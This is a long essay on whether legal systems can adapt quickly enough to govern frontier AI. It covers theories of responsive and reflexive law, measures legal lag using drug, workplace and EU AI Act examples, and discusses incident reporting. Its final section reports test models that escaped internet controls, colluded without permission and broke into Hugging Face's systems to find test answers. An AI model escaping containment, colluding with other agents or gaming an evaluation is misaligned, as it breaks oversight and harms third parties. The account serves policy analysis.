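# Can Legal Systems Become Responsive Enough to Govern Rapidly Advancing AI?

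## What it means for law to be responsive

Responsive law is a term from the sociology of law for a legal order in which officials revise rules in light of the rules' purposes and society's needs. Philippe Nonet and Philip Selznick introduced it in 1978 to distinguish such an order from law that serves those in power and from law that puts fixed rules and correct procedure above results. The idea is now being applied to the governance of artificial intelligence, where companies release more capable systems every few months, legislatures often need years to pass a statute, and rules that suit one generation of systems can miss the dangers of the next. Anyone designing a legal regime for these systems has to make it possible to learn quickly from failures without giving people reason to stop accepting the rules as binding.

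Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. Legislators often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Governments have several legal tools for dealing with AI companies, and some carry more weight than others. A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, can authorise an agency to make delegated rules. These bind companies just as the statute does, so long as the agency stays within its power. Guidance is an authority's published reading of the law. It does not bind companies, and a court may read the law differently, but companies tend to follow it because it shows how officials will probably treat them. Enforcement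 is what officials and courts do about a breach, from a warning letter to a fine or an order to withdraw a product. Officials can rewrite guidance in days, while amending a statute takes a vote of the legislature, which is also what gives the statute its greater weight.

Responsive regulation is a separate idea from responsive law, which concerns the rules themselves. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed responsive regulation in 1992 as an enforcement strategy in which inspectors start with persuasion and move up a pyramid of sanctions if persuasion fails. An agency could follow this strategy for decades without changing any rules.

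### Three types of legal order

Nonet and Selznick, in *Law and Society in Transition* (1978), sorted legal orders into repressive, autonomous and responsive. Under repressive law, rulers use legal institutions to keep order and secure their own authority, and little restrains their officials. Feeley (1979), in *Law, Legitimacy, and Symbols*, a review of the book, stressed the moralistic appeal of repressive law, whose defenders hold that only the efficient use of force can preserve a community's safety and morals.

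Autonomous law is roughly what people mean by the rule of law. Judges and lawyers keep law separate from politics, the same rules bind officials and citizens, and people accept a decision because the person who made it followed a fair procedure. People who think a rule is bad must try to change it through established channels. Officials tolerate disobedience only when it is meant to challenge a statute's validity.

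In a responsive legal system, officials answer for results as well as correct procedure. They treat rules as means to an end and rely on open-textured principles, which point to a goal but leave room for argument about what it requires in a given case.

Nonet and Selznick compared the types feature by feature, and a Japanese law publisher's online supplement, Yuhikaku's *法の三類型* ("Three Types of Law"), reproduces the comparison. These are its main rows in English:

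| | Repressive law | Autonomous law | Responsive law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Order | Legitimation | Competence |
| Source of legitimacy | Defence of society; reason of state | Fair procedure | Substantive justice |
| Rules | Crude and detailed, with a weak hold on those who make them | Elaborate; they bind rulers and ruled alike | Subordinate to principle and policy |
| Discretion | Pervasive and opportunistic | Narrow, within limits that rules set | Wide, but officials must explain the purpose it serves |
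| Coercion | Extensive, under weak restraints | Under legal restraints | Officials look for alternatives, such as incentives |
| Politics | Law serves power politics | Law stands apart from politics; separation of powers | Legal and political aims join; powers blend |
| Participation | Submissive compliance; criticism counts as disloyalty | Access through established procedures; legal criticism emerges | Wider access, as legal and social advocacy merge |

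"Competence" here means the capacity to solve problems. The rows on discretion and politics matter most, because they are where a responsive official resembles a repressive one. Both have more freedom than an autonomous official and are closer to politics. But a responsive official has a duty to explain decisions by the purpose of the rule. If that duty weakens, an outsider will find it hard to tell the two apart.

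These are ideal types, simplified models for comparison. Nonet and Selznick expected any real legal order to mix all three, with one usually dominant. A single modern state may try fraud cases by strict procedure, handle espionage with broad and secret discretion, and rewrite its pollution standards whenever the science changes. Feeley linked each type to particular philosophers: Thomas Hobbes, John Austin and Karl Marx to repressive law, Hans Kelsen to autonomous law, and Roscoe Pound, John Dewey and Ronald Dworkin to responsive law.

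### Why one type gives way to another

Nonet and Selznick held that each kind of law creates the pressures that undo it. Rulers under repressive law need more than force, so they use law to present their power as rightful. Once they claim to govern by law, their subjects can ask whether they obey it. The resulting pressure on rulers to obey the law leads to independent courts, fixed procedures and rules that bind officials, which are the features of autonomous law.

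Autonomous law has its own weakness in the way lawyers learn to reason. A judge who has to apply a general rule to a case nobody foresaw must eventually ask what the rule is for. Once judges reason this way, advocates do too, and they bring groups and causes into court that the old forms kept out. Meanwhile, officials start to follow rules rigidly for their own sake, people lose patience with legally correct decisions that help nobody, and demand grows for law guided by its purposes.

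Legal systems are not guaranteed to become more responsive. According to Feeley, Nonet and Selznick thought autonomous law was especially unstable and could turn into responsive law or slide back into repression. A country that writes its first AI statutes in haste could slide back, because the same impatience with procedure that opens the way to purposive rules can persuade people to let a minister simply decide.

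### Teubner and reflexive law

In *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), his answer to Nonet and Selznick, the German private law scholar Gunther Teubner argued that responsive law combines two kinds of law that lawmakers should keep separate. Substantive law prescribes conduct to achieve particular results. Reflexive law, his term, regulates how decisions are made by setting who takes part, what procedure they follow, and which body has the competence, or legal power, to decide a given matter. It leaves the decisions themselves to the people within the regulated institution.

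Contract law shows the difference between formal, substantive and reflexive law. Under formal law, Teubner's name for what Nonet and Selznick called autonomous law, a court asks only whether the parties reached a valid agreement, without considering its social effects. Under substantive law, legislatures and courts change the terms. Reflexive law regulates how the parties bargain, with the aim of evening out their power and making them take account of harm to outsiders. Within those limits, they may agree on whatever they like. Teubner's best example was collective bargaining between unions and employers, because the law settles who may bargain and how, and affects wages only indirectly.

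Teubner preferred the indirect route because of systems theory, especially the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann argued that modern society has divided into specialised systems, such as law, politics, the economy and science, each of which works on its own terms. Lawyers sort conduct into legal and illegal, while business people ask whether it is profitable. The systems consist of communications, not people, so a company's lawyer can take part in both law and the economy. Luhmann and Teubner called such systems autopoietic, from Greek words for "self-producing", because each makes its new elements out of its existing ones. In law, for example, court decisions cite rules, and rules are valid because courts apply them.

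Events outside a system affect it only after they are translated into its own terms. Scott gives an example in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, a survey of theories of regulation. Politicians attach criminal penalties to breaches of a regulatory statute because they want to stop some practice. When a case under the statute reaches a criminal court, judges apply the general principles of criminal law, such as proof of intent and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The judges have no interest in the politicians' aim as such, and these principles often interfere with it.

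Teubner (1984), in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, argued that legislators can at most prompt an organisation's own processes of self-regulation from outside, without controlling the result. Legislators usually assume that if they choose a goal and select a legal programme, behaviour will change to match. That direct causal link does not exist if other systems translate everything that reaches them. Teubner (2024), in *My Numerous Detours*, later wrote that systems theory had made him give up "all my fantasies of direct social regulation through law".

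Teubner disagreed with Nonet and Selznick about why law changes as well as about the remedy. They traced legal change mainly to forces within law, which society could help or hinder. He considered this a theory of "law without society", and he expected social conditions to favour the reflexive half of responsive law and frustrate the substantive half. While their responsive official looks for social problems that need a legal answer, Teubner's lawmaker looks for places where a legal change could get an organisation to deal with a problem itself, without destroying what is valuable in how it works. He saw participation mainly as a way to make institutions sensitive to the harm they do to others, more than as a way to give individuals a greater say.

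He named the ways in which regulation fails the "regulatory trilemma". The passage that later writers quote comes from Teubner (1984), in *After legal instrumentalism*, which first appeared as a working paper. Lawmakers who misjudge the system they want to regulate meet one of three results:

- **Mutual indifference.** The rule has no effect. A frontier developer's lawyers file the required safety statement while its engineers work exactly as before.
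- **Over-legalisation of society.** The rule bites so hard that it damages what it regulates. If every alarming test result can become evidence in a lawsuit, researchers learn to run fewer tests or to stop writing the results down.
- **Over-socialisation of law.** The damage falls on the law. An agency that lacks expertise adopts the industry's own tests and vocabulary, until "illegal" comes to mean no more than "below the score that the companies chose".

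The AI examples are not Teubner's, but they show why the trilemma is useful to someone drafting rules. It distinguishes failures that look similar but need different remedies. More severe penalties, for example, might fix indifference but would make over-legalisation worse.

*Legal Forms and Reflexive Legal Forms* (Ubilla, 2024) reconstructs a disagreement between Luhmann and his follower Teubner over whether law can steer society. Luhmann held that nobody can use law as an instrument of social engineering, and that trying to do so endangers law itself. Teubner thought steering was possible as long as it respects how both law and the system being steered reproduce themselves.

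### One concealed finding under four kinds of law

Suppose Merrow, a frontier AI developer, tests a new model six weeks before release. A tester discovers that the model can guide an untrained person through an attack on the control software of a water-treatment plant. Merrow's managers add a filter that refuses such requests, release the model on schedule and tell no authority. Two months later, a former employee tells a newspaper. The statute in force requires developers to report any event in which a model causes harm, but nobody has used this model for an attack.

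Under repressive law, the interior ministry acts first and finds a legal ground afterwards. Officers seize the model, question the former employee as harshly as the managers, and stop the newspaper from printing more. The ministry may keep the capability for its own use. It does not pursue a rival developer that hid a similar finding but has friends in government. This may well contain the danger quickly. But other developers learn that their safety depends on the government's favour, and they have strong reason to keep fewer records.

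A regulator in an autonomous order compares the facts with the statute. No model has caused harm, so Merrow did not have to report anything, and a court would overturn a fine. Merrow's lawyers are right, and the same reading protects every other company from duties that officials invent after the event. Until the legislature amends the statute, other developers can lawfully stay silent too.

Responsive officials ask what the reporting duty is for. If legislators wanted early warning, the duty should cover dangerous capabilities that a company finds in testing as well as injuries. The regulator proposes a delegated rule covering both, or guidance if its powers go no further, and invites objections. It also asks why Merrow kept quiet. If the managers feared that a report would be used as evidence against them, the regulator may offer a safe harbour, which protects those who report from some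 penalties. Punishing Merrow for missing a purpose that it could only have guessed at would be unfair, so a careful regulator follows the restraint of autonomous law and applies the wider duty only to later cases.

Reflexive law sets duties before the discovery, without mentioning water plants. It requires each developer to test models before release, name an officer who can stop a release, protect staff who object, and record its reasons for going ahead where outside examiners can read them. After the newspaper story, investigators ask whether the tester's finding reached someone who was free to act on it. But Merrow could have met all these duties and still decided to say nothing. A procedure that ends inside the company leaves the decision with the people whose judgement is in doubt, so a reflexive statute for frontier developers needs at least one step in which someone outside the company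 receives the finding.

A real regime can combine three of these. Reflexive duties make it more likely that someone will look for dangerous capabilities and record the findings. Responsive revision broadens the reporting rule when a case exposes a gap, and autonomous law's requirement of notice protects the company that the old rule did not cover.

### Objections and replies

Critics attacked the theory of stages at once. Feeley found little in the book to show that the types occur in any order. He could not tell whether the sequence was meant to cover all of Western civilisation or only American law since Vietnam, and he noted that the book did not mention legislation, even in its index, although its subject was legal change. He suggested that the three types are better understood as features of every legal system, in permanent tension. In *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, Blankenburg (1984)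 argued that lawyers have repeatedly formalised the law and then returned to looser standards of substance, which looks more like a cycle than a progression. The Prussian code that Frederick the Great ordered in 1780 was meant to be so precise that whole classes of advocates would lose their work, yet it left large areas to guilds and landowners, and so met Teubner's test for reflexive law two centuries before he proposed it. Blankenburg thought that only autonomous law was based on a real period, the United States of the early nineteenth century.

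Nonet and Selznick had already conceded much of this when they wrote that a developmental model cannot predict what will happen. Teubner replied to Blankenburg that legal evolution need not mean fixed stages or progress. It can mean variation, selection and retention, within law and in the systems around it. With this definition Teubner keeps the word "evolution" but gives up most of the forecast. The types can still help diagnose what kind of authority an AI statute claims and how it may go wrong, but they give no reason to expect that a responsive statute will come next because autonomous ones have disappointed.

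A deeper objection is that officials who revise rules according to their results must know what those results are, what caused them and what a different rule would do. Teubner thought that a legal order that took this requirement seriously would need models of society so complex that they "rapidly surpass the cognitive competence of any existing legal system". Frontier AI is a hard case because even developers discover some of what their models can do only after training them.

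Reflexive law requires officials to know less, because they need to understand how a company reaches decisions rather than everything its products may do. But this advantage depends on conditions that AI may not meet. Teubner admitted that the strategy fails where differences of power and information are too great for the law to even out, and he called his own example of consumer protection shaky for that reason. Blankenburg doubted that any such advantage lasts. In his examples, procedural laws left gaps that supervisors and participatory bodies filled with detailed rules, so regulation grew. He added that boards and committees created to bring criticism into an organisation can instead absorb it, as critics of German school regulation had found. An AI developer's internal safety committee could do the same.

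The better defense of responsive law is that officials who can correct a standard later do not have to get it right at the start. Scott describes any system of control as having a standard, a means of monitoring, and a way of bringing conduct back into line. Officials who rely on later correction need monitoring to find out when the standard is wrong. That is easier than foreseeing the problem, but only if somebody reports what happened and somebody competent looks into it. Merrow's silence would have kept even the most open-minded regulator from finding out.

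Nonet and Selznick raised the remaining objection themselves. Their epilogue, as Blankenburg reports it, called responsive law a "precarious ideal" and acknowledged that repressive law might return. A legal order that combines legal and political aims and lets officials reason from purposes gives up some of autonomous law's limits on power. Purposes are also easier to stretch than rules, so officials could cite "public safety" to justify closing a newspaper as well as requiring reports of dangerous capabilities.

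Luhmann's theory explains what law could lose by becoming more responsive. As Ubilla summarises it, law's social function is to keep certain expectations stable even when events disappoint them. Luhmann called these expectations normative, and called those that people revise after disappointment cognitive. Engineers revise their beliefs about bridges when one collapses, but people don't conclude from a break-in that burglary is acceptable. Under responsive law, officials must treat more legal expectations as cognitive, revising them as they learn. If this goes too far, people can no longer count on the law, and whoever influences what officials learn can influence the law.

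Ubilla argues that the two orientations can grow together and that lawmakers can design legal forms that combine them, using a new Chilean property right for conservation as an example. One example from land law is weak support for a claim about AI, but the distinction between the orientations is still useful. In a reporting regime, the duty to tell the authorities the truth can stay fixed whatever happens, while the list of findings that trigger the duty changes with each year's models. If a statute states clearly which of its parts may change, who may change them and for what purpose, it is harder to pass off political changes as learning.

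### Three senses of legitimacy

A rule is legitimate when people have reason to accept it as binding even if they dislike it. Legitimacy takes different forms. A rule has lawful authority if the body that made it had the legal power to do so. Its procedure is fair if the people it affects could learn of it in advance, put their case to an impartial decision-maker, receive reasons for the decision and appeal. Democratic consent requires that the rule's makers answer to voters, who can replace them and have it changed.

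A rule can have one of these and lack the others. An agency that issues an emergency order to AI companies overnight may have full statutory authority but give nobody a hearing. A council of careful experts may hear everyone but not be accountable to voters. A newly elected parliament may, with voters' support, pass a special act punishing Merrow for conduct that was lawful at the time. Critics who call an AI rule illegitimate often mean only one of these defects, and fixing it may not fix the others. Courts have tests for some of these defects, chiefly those of authority and procedure.

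Autonomous law bases its legitimacy on authority and procedure. Responsive law also bases it on results, which Nonet and Selznick called substantive justice. Relying on results has a drawback. Teubner, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, argued that a state which takes responsibility for social outcomes can no longer pass them off as natural, so it comes to depend on mass loyalty for its decisions. Habermas concluded that modern states must find their legitimacy in procedure. Where people no longer share ultimate beliefs, "the formal conditions of justification themselves obtain legitimating force".

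Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, argues that legitimacy depends on "structured friction", meaning procedural time, the giving of reasons, and room to contest and revise an interpretation. He is responding to a proposal by the legal scholars Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie to remove uncertainty from law by letting predictive software settle legal questions immediately. An agency that amends its AI rules every few months is far from doing that, but Markou's argument partly applies to it, because companies and citizens cannot contest a rule that has changed again before their case comes up.

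Belief in a law's legitimacy also differs from legitimacy itself. Feeley complained that Nonet and Selznick never separated the law's practical effects from its symbolic ones. He drew on the political scientist Murray Edelman, who studied how government actions can placate the public regardless of what they achieve. An AI statute might calm voters without changing developers' conduct, and for a while the public would accept it more than it deserved.

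The opposite case is likely to be more common. If the wider reporting duty works, no one attacks the water plant, and the regulator has no event to point to. Disasters that did not happen persuade few people, least of all the companies that bear the cost of preventing them. Regulators who revise rules quickly for safety will therefore seldom be able to justify the changes on safety grounds alone. They will also have to show that the statute gave them the power, that they heard objections, and that the legislature can still overrule them.

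## Measuring how far law lags behind AI

After officials learn from a failure, they still have to turn the lesson into a rule, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Legal scholars call the resulting gap the pacing problem, a phrase used in the title of a 2011 book on emerging technologies edited by Gary Marchant and two others.

Working faster would not solve the problem on its own, because lawmakers often don't know what to do. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem he described is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, firms and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

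Writers on AI policy describe a newer version of Collingridge's dilemma, the "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 independent experts, warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried that the technology would become hard to change, and the experts also worry that bad rules will become hard to change.

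The previous year's edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), applied the dilemma to the risk that people lose control of AI systems. If progress is extremely rapid, officials who wait for a clear sign of danger may not have time to solve the technical problems and train the staff they need. The term has since spread into American policy, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's 2025 frontier AI law as an attempt to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules.

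*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at the frontier developer Google DeepMind, argues that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable for severe harms, even though precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. It proposes deferring some other risks, partly because capabilities do not usually jump when the inputs to training grow steadily. Deferring a risk is safe only if the law can act soon enough once the evidence arrives, so it helps to know how long lawmakers usually take.

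### Four intervals and a ratio

Legal lag is the time between an event that shows a rule is needed and the day when people obey a rule that meets the need. It has four parts:

- **Event to notice:** the time until an authority that can act learns of the event.
- **Notice to decision:** the time until a legislature or agency adopts a rule.
- **Decision to force:** the time until the rule starts to bind anyone.
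- **Force to compliance:** the time until those it binds obey it.

Added together, the parts give the lag:

Lag = (notice − event) + (decision − notice) + (force − decision) + (compliance − force) = compliance − event

The total depends only on the first and last dates, because the dates in the middle cancel. The parts are still worth recording, because different people cause the delay in each. A company that hides a finding lengthens the wait for notice, legislators and judges lengthen the wait for a decision, and firms that win a long transition period delay when the rule binds them.

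To compare the lag with the speed of AI, divide it by the time between model generations:

Ratio = lag ÷ time between generations

If the lag is 24 months and a new generation arrives every six, the ratio is 4. Developers will have released four generations before anyone complies with the rule that the first one prompted. A ratio below 1 means compliance begins before the next generation arrives.

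The measured lag depends on which event analysts count from, and they may reasonably choose different ones. Averages also understate the lag because they include only the rules that lawmakers finished. The longest lags, those of rules that were never made, are left out.

### The elixir deaths of 1937

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which the law did not require. It sent out 633 shipments, and more than 100 people died. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the case in the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

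The first shipments left in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, and on 14 October a New York physician told the FDA. About 1.3 months passed between the first shipments and official notice. The gap is shorter if measured from the first death, since victims were ill for one to three weeks.

President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, 254 days after the FDA heard of the deaths. According to the FDA, the public outcry reshaped the drug provisions and pushed the bill through Congress. The section on new drugs took effect the same day, though most of the act took effect a year later. Manufacturers now had to satisfy the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, which left little room for delay between the section taking effect and manufacturers complying. The whole lag was about 9.6 months.

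That figure makes Congress look faster than it was, because Congress had been considering reform for years. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first bill, S. 1944, on 12 June 1933, according to FDA Law Blog's *Diamond Jubilee* (2013). The FDA heard about the elixir 52 months later, and the law was signed just over 60 months after that first bill. An analyst could also start the count from an earlier drug, dinitrophenol. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out in 1937 that it had come on the market some years before, had killed and blinded people, and was still doing so.

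Congress acted quickly because it already had a bill. Ballentine writes that by 1937 legislators had settled most of their arguments but had stalled. After the deaths, they added the new-drug section to the nearly finished text, so the 9.6 months were the time Congress took to amend and finish a law it had already drafted. Similarly, in 1962 the thalidomide disaster in Europe prompted Congress to pass drug amendments that were already pending.

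Before the new act, nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the elixir, and they and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. Their legal ground was misbranding, because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery.

### Seven years for a workplace rule

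An agency can take years to issue a rule even when it has standing authority to do so, though it might be expected to move faster than a legislature. In a 2012 study, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 58 significant safety and health standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

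Those years cover roughly the time from notice to decision. The GAO's measure did not include the time before OSHA took up a hazard or the time employers then needed to comply, and it could not include standards that OSHA started but never issued. The true average lag is therefore longer than seven years.

The GAO's explanation was a growing list of procedural requirements, changing priorities and a demanding standard of judicial review. Administrative lawyers call this hardening of procedure ossification. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), drawing on Thomas McGarity's account of it, writes in *Law Proofing the Future* that agency lawyers draft rules with possible lawsuits in mind as well as public comment. Officials who want to avoid the process turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are faster but less open and less accountable to the public.

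### The EU AI Act and Colorado's act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council signed it on 13 June 2024, nearly 38 months later. The Act entered into force that August, but its rules apply in stages. The bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were scheduled to take effect in August 2026.

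Before that last date arrived, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027. It did so in 2026, after the Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The new date is August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The wait for the rules on hiring and credit, measured from the proposal, grew from about 63 months to 79.

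The duties for general-purpose models need a different starting date because the Commission's proposal had no chapter on those models. Legislators added one to a bill already in progress, as happened with the American drug law. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, takes this addition as proof that nobody can predict what AI will become. If the count starts with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, legislators took 18.5 months to adopt the chapter, and it bound companies 13.6 months later.

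The compliance date is harder to determine. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the expert report, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, a year after the duties began. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The lag for general-purpose models is between 32 and 56 months, depending on which date counts as compliance.

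EU officials will face a further lag whenever the AI Act needs revising. Schrepel compared eight EU digital laws and found that their review cycles, where they exist, are typically three or five years. The AI Act provides for reviews of its lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and of its governance every four years. Only the Commission can start a revision, and it is free to decline.

Colorado's legislature acted much sooner than most. The governor signed the state's AI act on 17 May 2024. It required developers to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The duties were to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed them to the end of June 2026 and then reportedly replaced the act before it took effect. A ranking of responsiveness by date of signature would put Colorado near the top, yet no company ever had to obey the original duties. The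 dates are equally consistent with legislators correcting a premature law before it did damage and with companies delaying an unwelcome one until it was replaced.

### How fast the models change

"Generation" has no standard meaning for AI models. In early December 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and judged it more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical respects. The interval between generations is perhaps three months if an analyst counts every such intermediate release, but may be a year if they count only models that begin with a new pretraining run, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of data. Six months is a reasonable working assumption.

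Other measures show how much AI can change before the law catches up. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual survey, *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026), reported that agents now do valuable work in software and science. According to a Korean summary of the survey, *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), models are reaching the top scores on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks within months, although researchers designed those tests to last for years. The summary also reports that the cost of running a model that reaches a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023.

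At that rate, the cost halves every 3.3 months and falls to about 8 percent of its starting level in a year (0.53⁴). An ability that only a few rich companies could afford when a rule was proposed may therefore be cheap by the time the rule takes effect. Over the 9.6 months between the first elixir shipments and the 1938 act, the cost would fall to about an eighth of its starting level.

The pace may be rising too. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported in November that evaluators thought Anthropic, another frontier developer, had doubled its pace of progress. This is a newsletter's account of one company, so it is better treated as a reason to test a shorter interval than as a forecast.

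The table below gives each lag in months and divides it by six. Drugs in 1937 did not come in generations, so the ratio in that row shows how many generations of AI would pass if Congress took as long to act on AI today.

| Rule and starting date | Event to notice | Notice to decision | Decision to force | Force to compliance | Lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US new-drug section, from first elixir shipments | 1.3 | 8.3 | 0 | about 0 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
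| Average OSHA standard, 1981–2010 | not counted | over 84 | not counted | not counted | over 84 | over 14 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, from ChatGPT's release | 0 | 18.5 | 13.6 | 0 to 24 | 32.1 to 56.1 | 5.4 to 9.4 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, from the proposal | not counted | 37.8 | 41.6 | not yet known | at least 79.4 | at least 13.2 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | not counted | not counted | never | never | no end | no end |

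If generations came only once a year, the ratio for the drug law would fall to 0.8, making it the only rule in the table to keep up. If they came every three months, even the drug law would arrive three generations late, and the EU's general-purpose duties would arrive 11 to 19 generations late. The slower rules would lag at either interval.

Governments and companies can also lower the ratio by slowing model development. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reported on 1 December that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks. Anthropic had also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors. If such a wait lengthened the time between generations from six months to nine, the ratio for the EU's general-purpose duties would drop to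 between 3.6 and 6.2, a smaller reduction than halving the lag would bring.

### When a short lag does harm

A law passed quickly can still be a bad one. Deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, appeared in 2017, and by the end of 2019 Virginia, California and China had all restricted them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues use these laws as an example of treating symptoms. Virginia banned only one use, pornography made without the subject's consent, and critics found California's law full of loopholes. Lawmakers who concentrated on video also risked missing fake text, which may be more useful to propagandists. According to Liu and colleagues, lawmakers who react to each vivid case focus on the problems that get the most publicity instead of the most severe ones.

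The definition of legal lag allows for this in principle, because the lag ends only when people obey a rule that meets the need. It may take years to find out whether a rule meets that need.

Dickinson goes further and argues that lawmakers should rarely write laws for new technologies. He describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation, from the printing press to the comic books that American senators investigated in 1954. He says most of the wrongs people fear from AI are old ones committed with new tools, and that the general law of fraud, negligence, contract and consumer protection already covers them. For example, a shopping site that shows a fake countdown timer deceives its customers whatever software it uses. Courts can apply broad standards such as reasonable care to facts that no legislator foresaw.

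He gives two main reasons why special laws go wrong. The first is that they entrench incumbents. Legislators who do not understand a technology ask the companies that do, and those companies recommend rules resembling their own practices. Large firms can also absorb compliance costs. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be a statute that copied the largest developers' safety tests, which could also lead to what Teubner called the over-socialisation of law.

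The other reason is that laws age. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to punish hackers who broke into government systems, and in 1996 extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. Once office workers had computers, the ban on exceeding "authorized access" could be read to make checking personal email against an employer's policy a federal offence. The Supreme Court narrowed that reading in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Dickinson concludes that legal change should be rare, modest and general, that courts should do most of the adapting, and that innovators should be free to proceed until they demonstrably cause harm.

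His example also counts against his remedy. The judges he wants to rely on took 25 years to correct the act after Congress broadened it, and federal appeals courts disagreed for much of that time. Courts also lag because they must wait for an injury, a plaintiff and an appeal. If a generation of AI lasts six months, 25 years is 50 generations.

The elixir is a harder case for him. General law reached Massengill only because of how the product happened to be labelled. Selling an untested poison as medicine was lawful, and the company's owner denied any responsibility for the deaths. Courts could have awarded the families damages afterwards but could not have stopped the sale beforehand. Ballentine credits the new-drug section with saving the United States from thalidomide 25 years later. Dickinson replies, in effect, that the FDA has since become too cautious, because the public blames it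 for harmful drugs and never sees the patients who died waiting for good ones. Both effects are plausible, and neither anecdote can settle which is larger for drugs. But the argument for checking before release is strongest where a single failure could kill many people and no payment could repair the damage.

Regulators who wait for harm also assume that the evidence will eventually appear. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that demands for more evidence helped the tobacco industry delay regulation in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry do the same in the 1980s. They argue that regulators' first aim should be to produce evidence, by making it easier to identify and study risks. The elixir case supports them, because a few simple animal tests, or a reading of the medical journals of the day, would have revealed the danger, but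 the law didn't require anyone to look.

Waiting to regulate does not prevent entrenchment either. Skladany warns in *Adaptive AI Laws* that delay can create new billionaires ready to capture later regulation. He adds that many AI engineers admit to neglecting safeguards because, without rules, they fear falling behind less careful competitors. Both early and late rules could therefore hurt small firms.

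Dickinson's argument is strongest against detailed, permanent rules for harms that a court can remedy. It is much weaker against disclosure duties, which, like reflexive law, require officials to know less about the technology. These duties still cost small firms more relative to their size, but legislators can exempt them.

His warnings also matter more for the time from notice to decision than for the time from event to notice. Rushing a decision leaves people less time to object, and ossification makes the mistakes slow to undo. Shortening the time from event to notice deprives no one of a hearing. In 1937 Massengill knew its elixir was poisonous before the FDA's inspectors arrived. It had already telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA learned of the deaths because a physician in New York chose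 to report them.

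## Deciding which incidents must be reported

AI regulators also depended on voluntary reporting in the summer of 2026. That July, models that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI told Hugging Face, the public and the European Union's regulator. California officials read the state's 2025 law on frontier models as not requiring OpenAI to tell them.

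### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI tested several of its models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure how well they could attack computer systems. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, cooperated with one another without permission, and entered outside systems to look for the test's answers. An internal research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, did most of this.

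OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, access the internet in violation of the rules in late May. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff opened an incident, made repairs and let the tests resume without realizing that the agents were working together. By 11 July, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

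Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous AI system and more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face had detected the intruder but did not know whose it was. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but staff found no sign of tampering with public models. They had already told law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models behind the attack were its own.

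OpenAI later let in outside investigators on agreed terms. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found the agents' communication channel and that 700 joined the attack.

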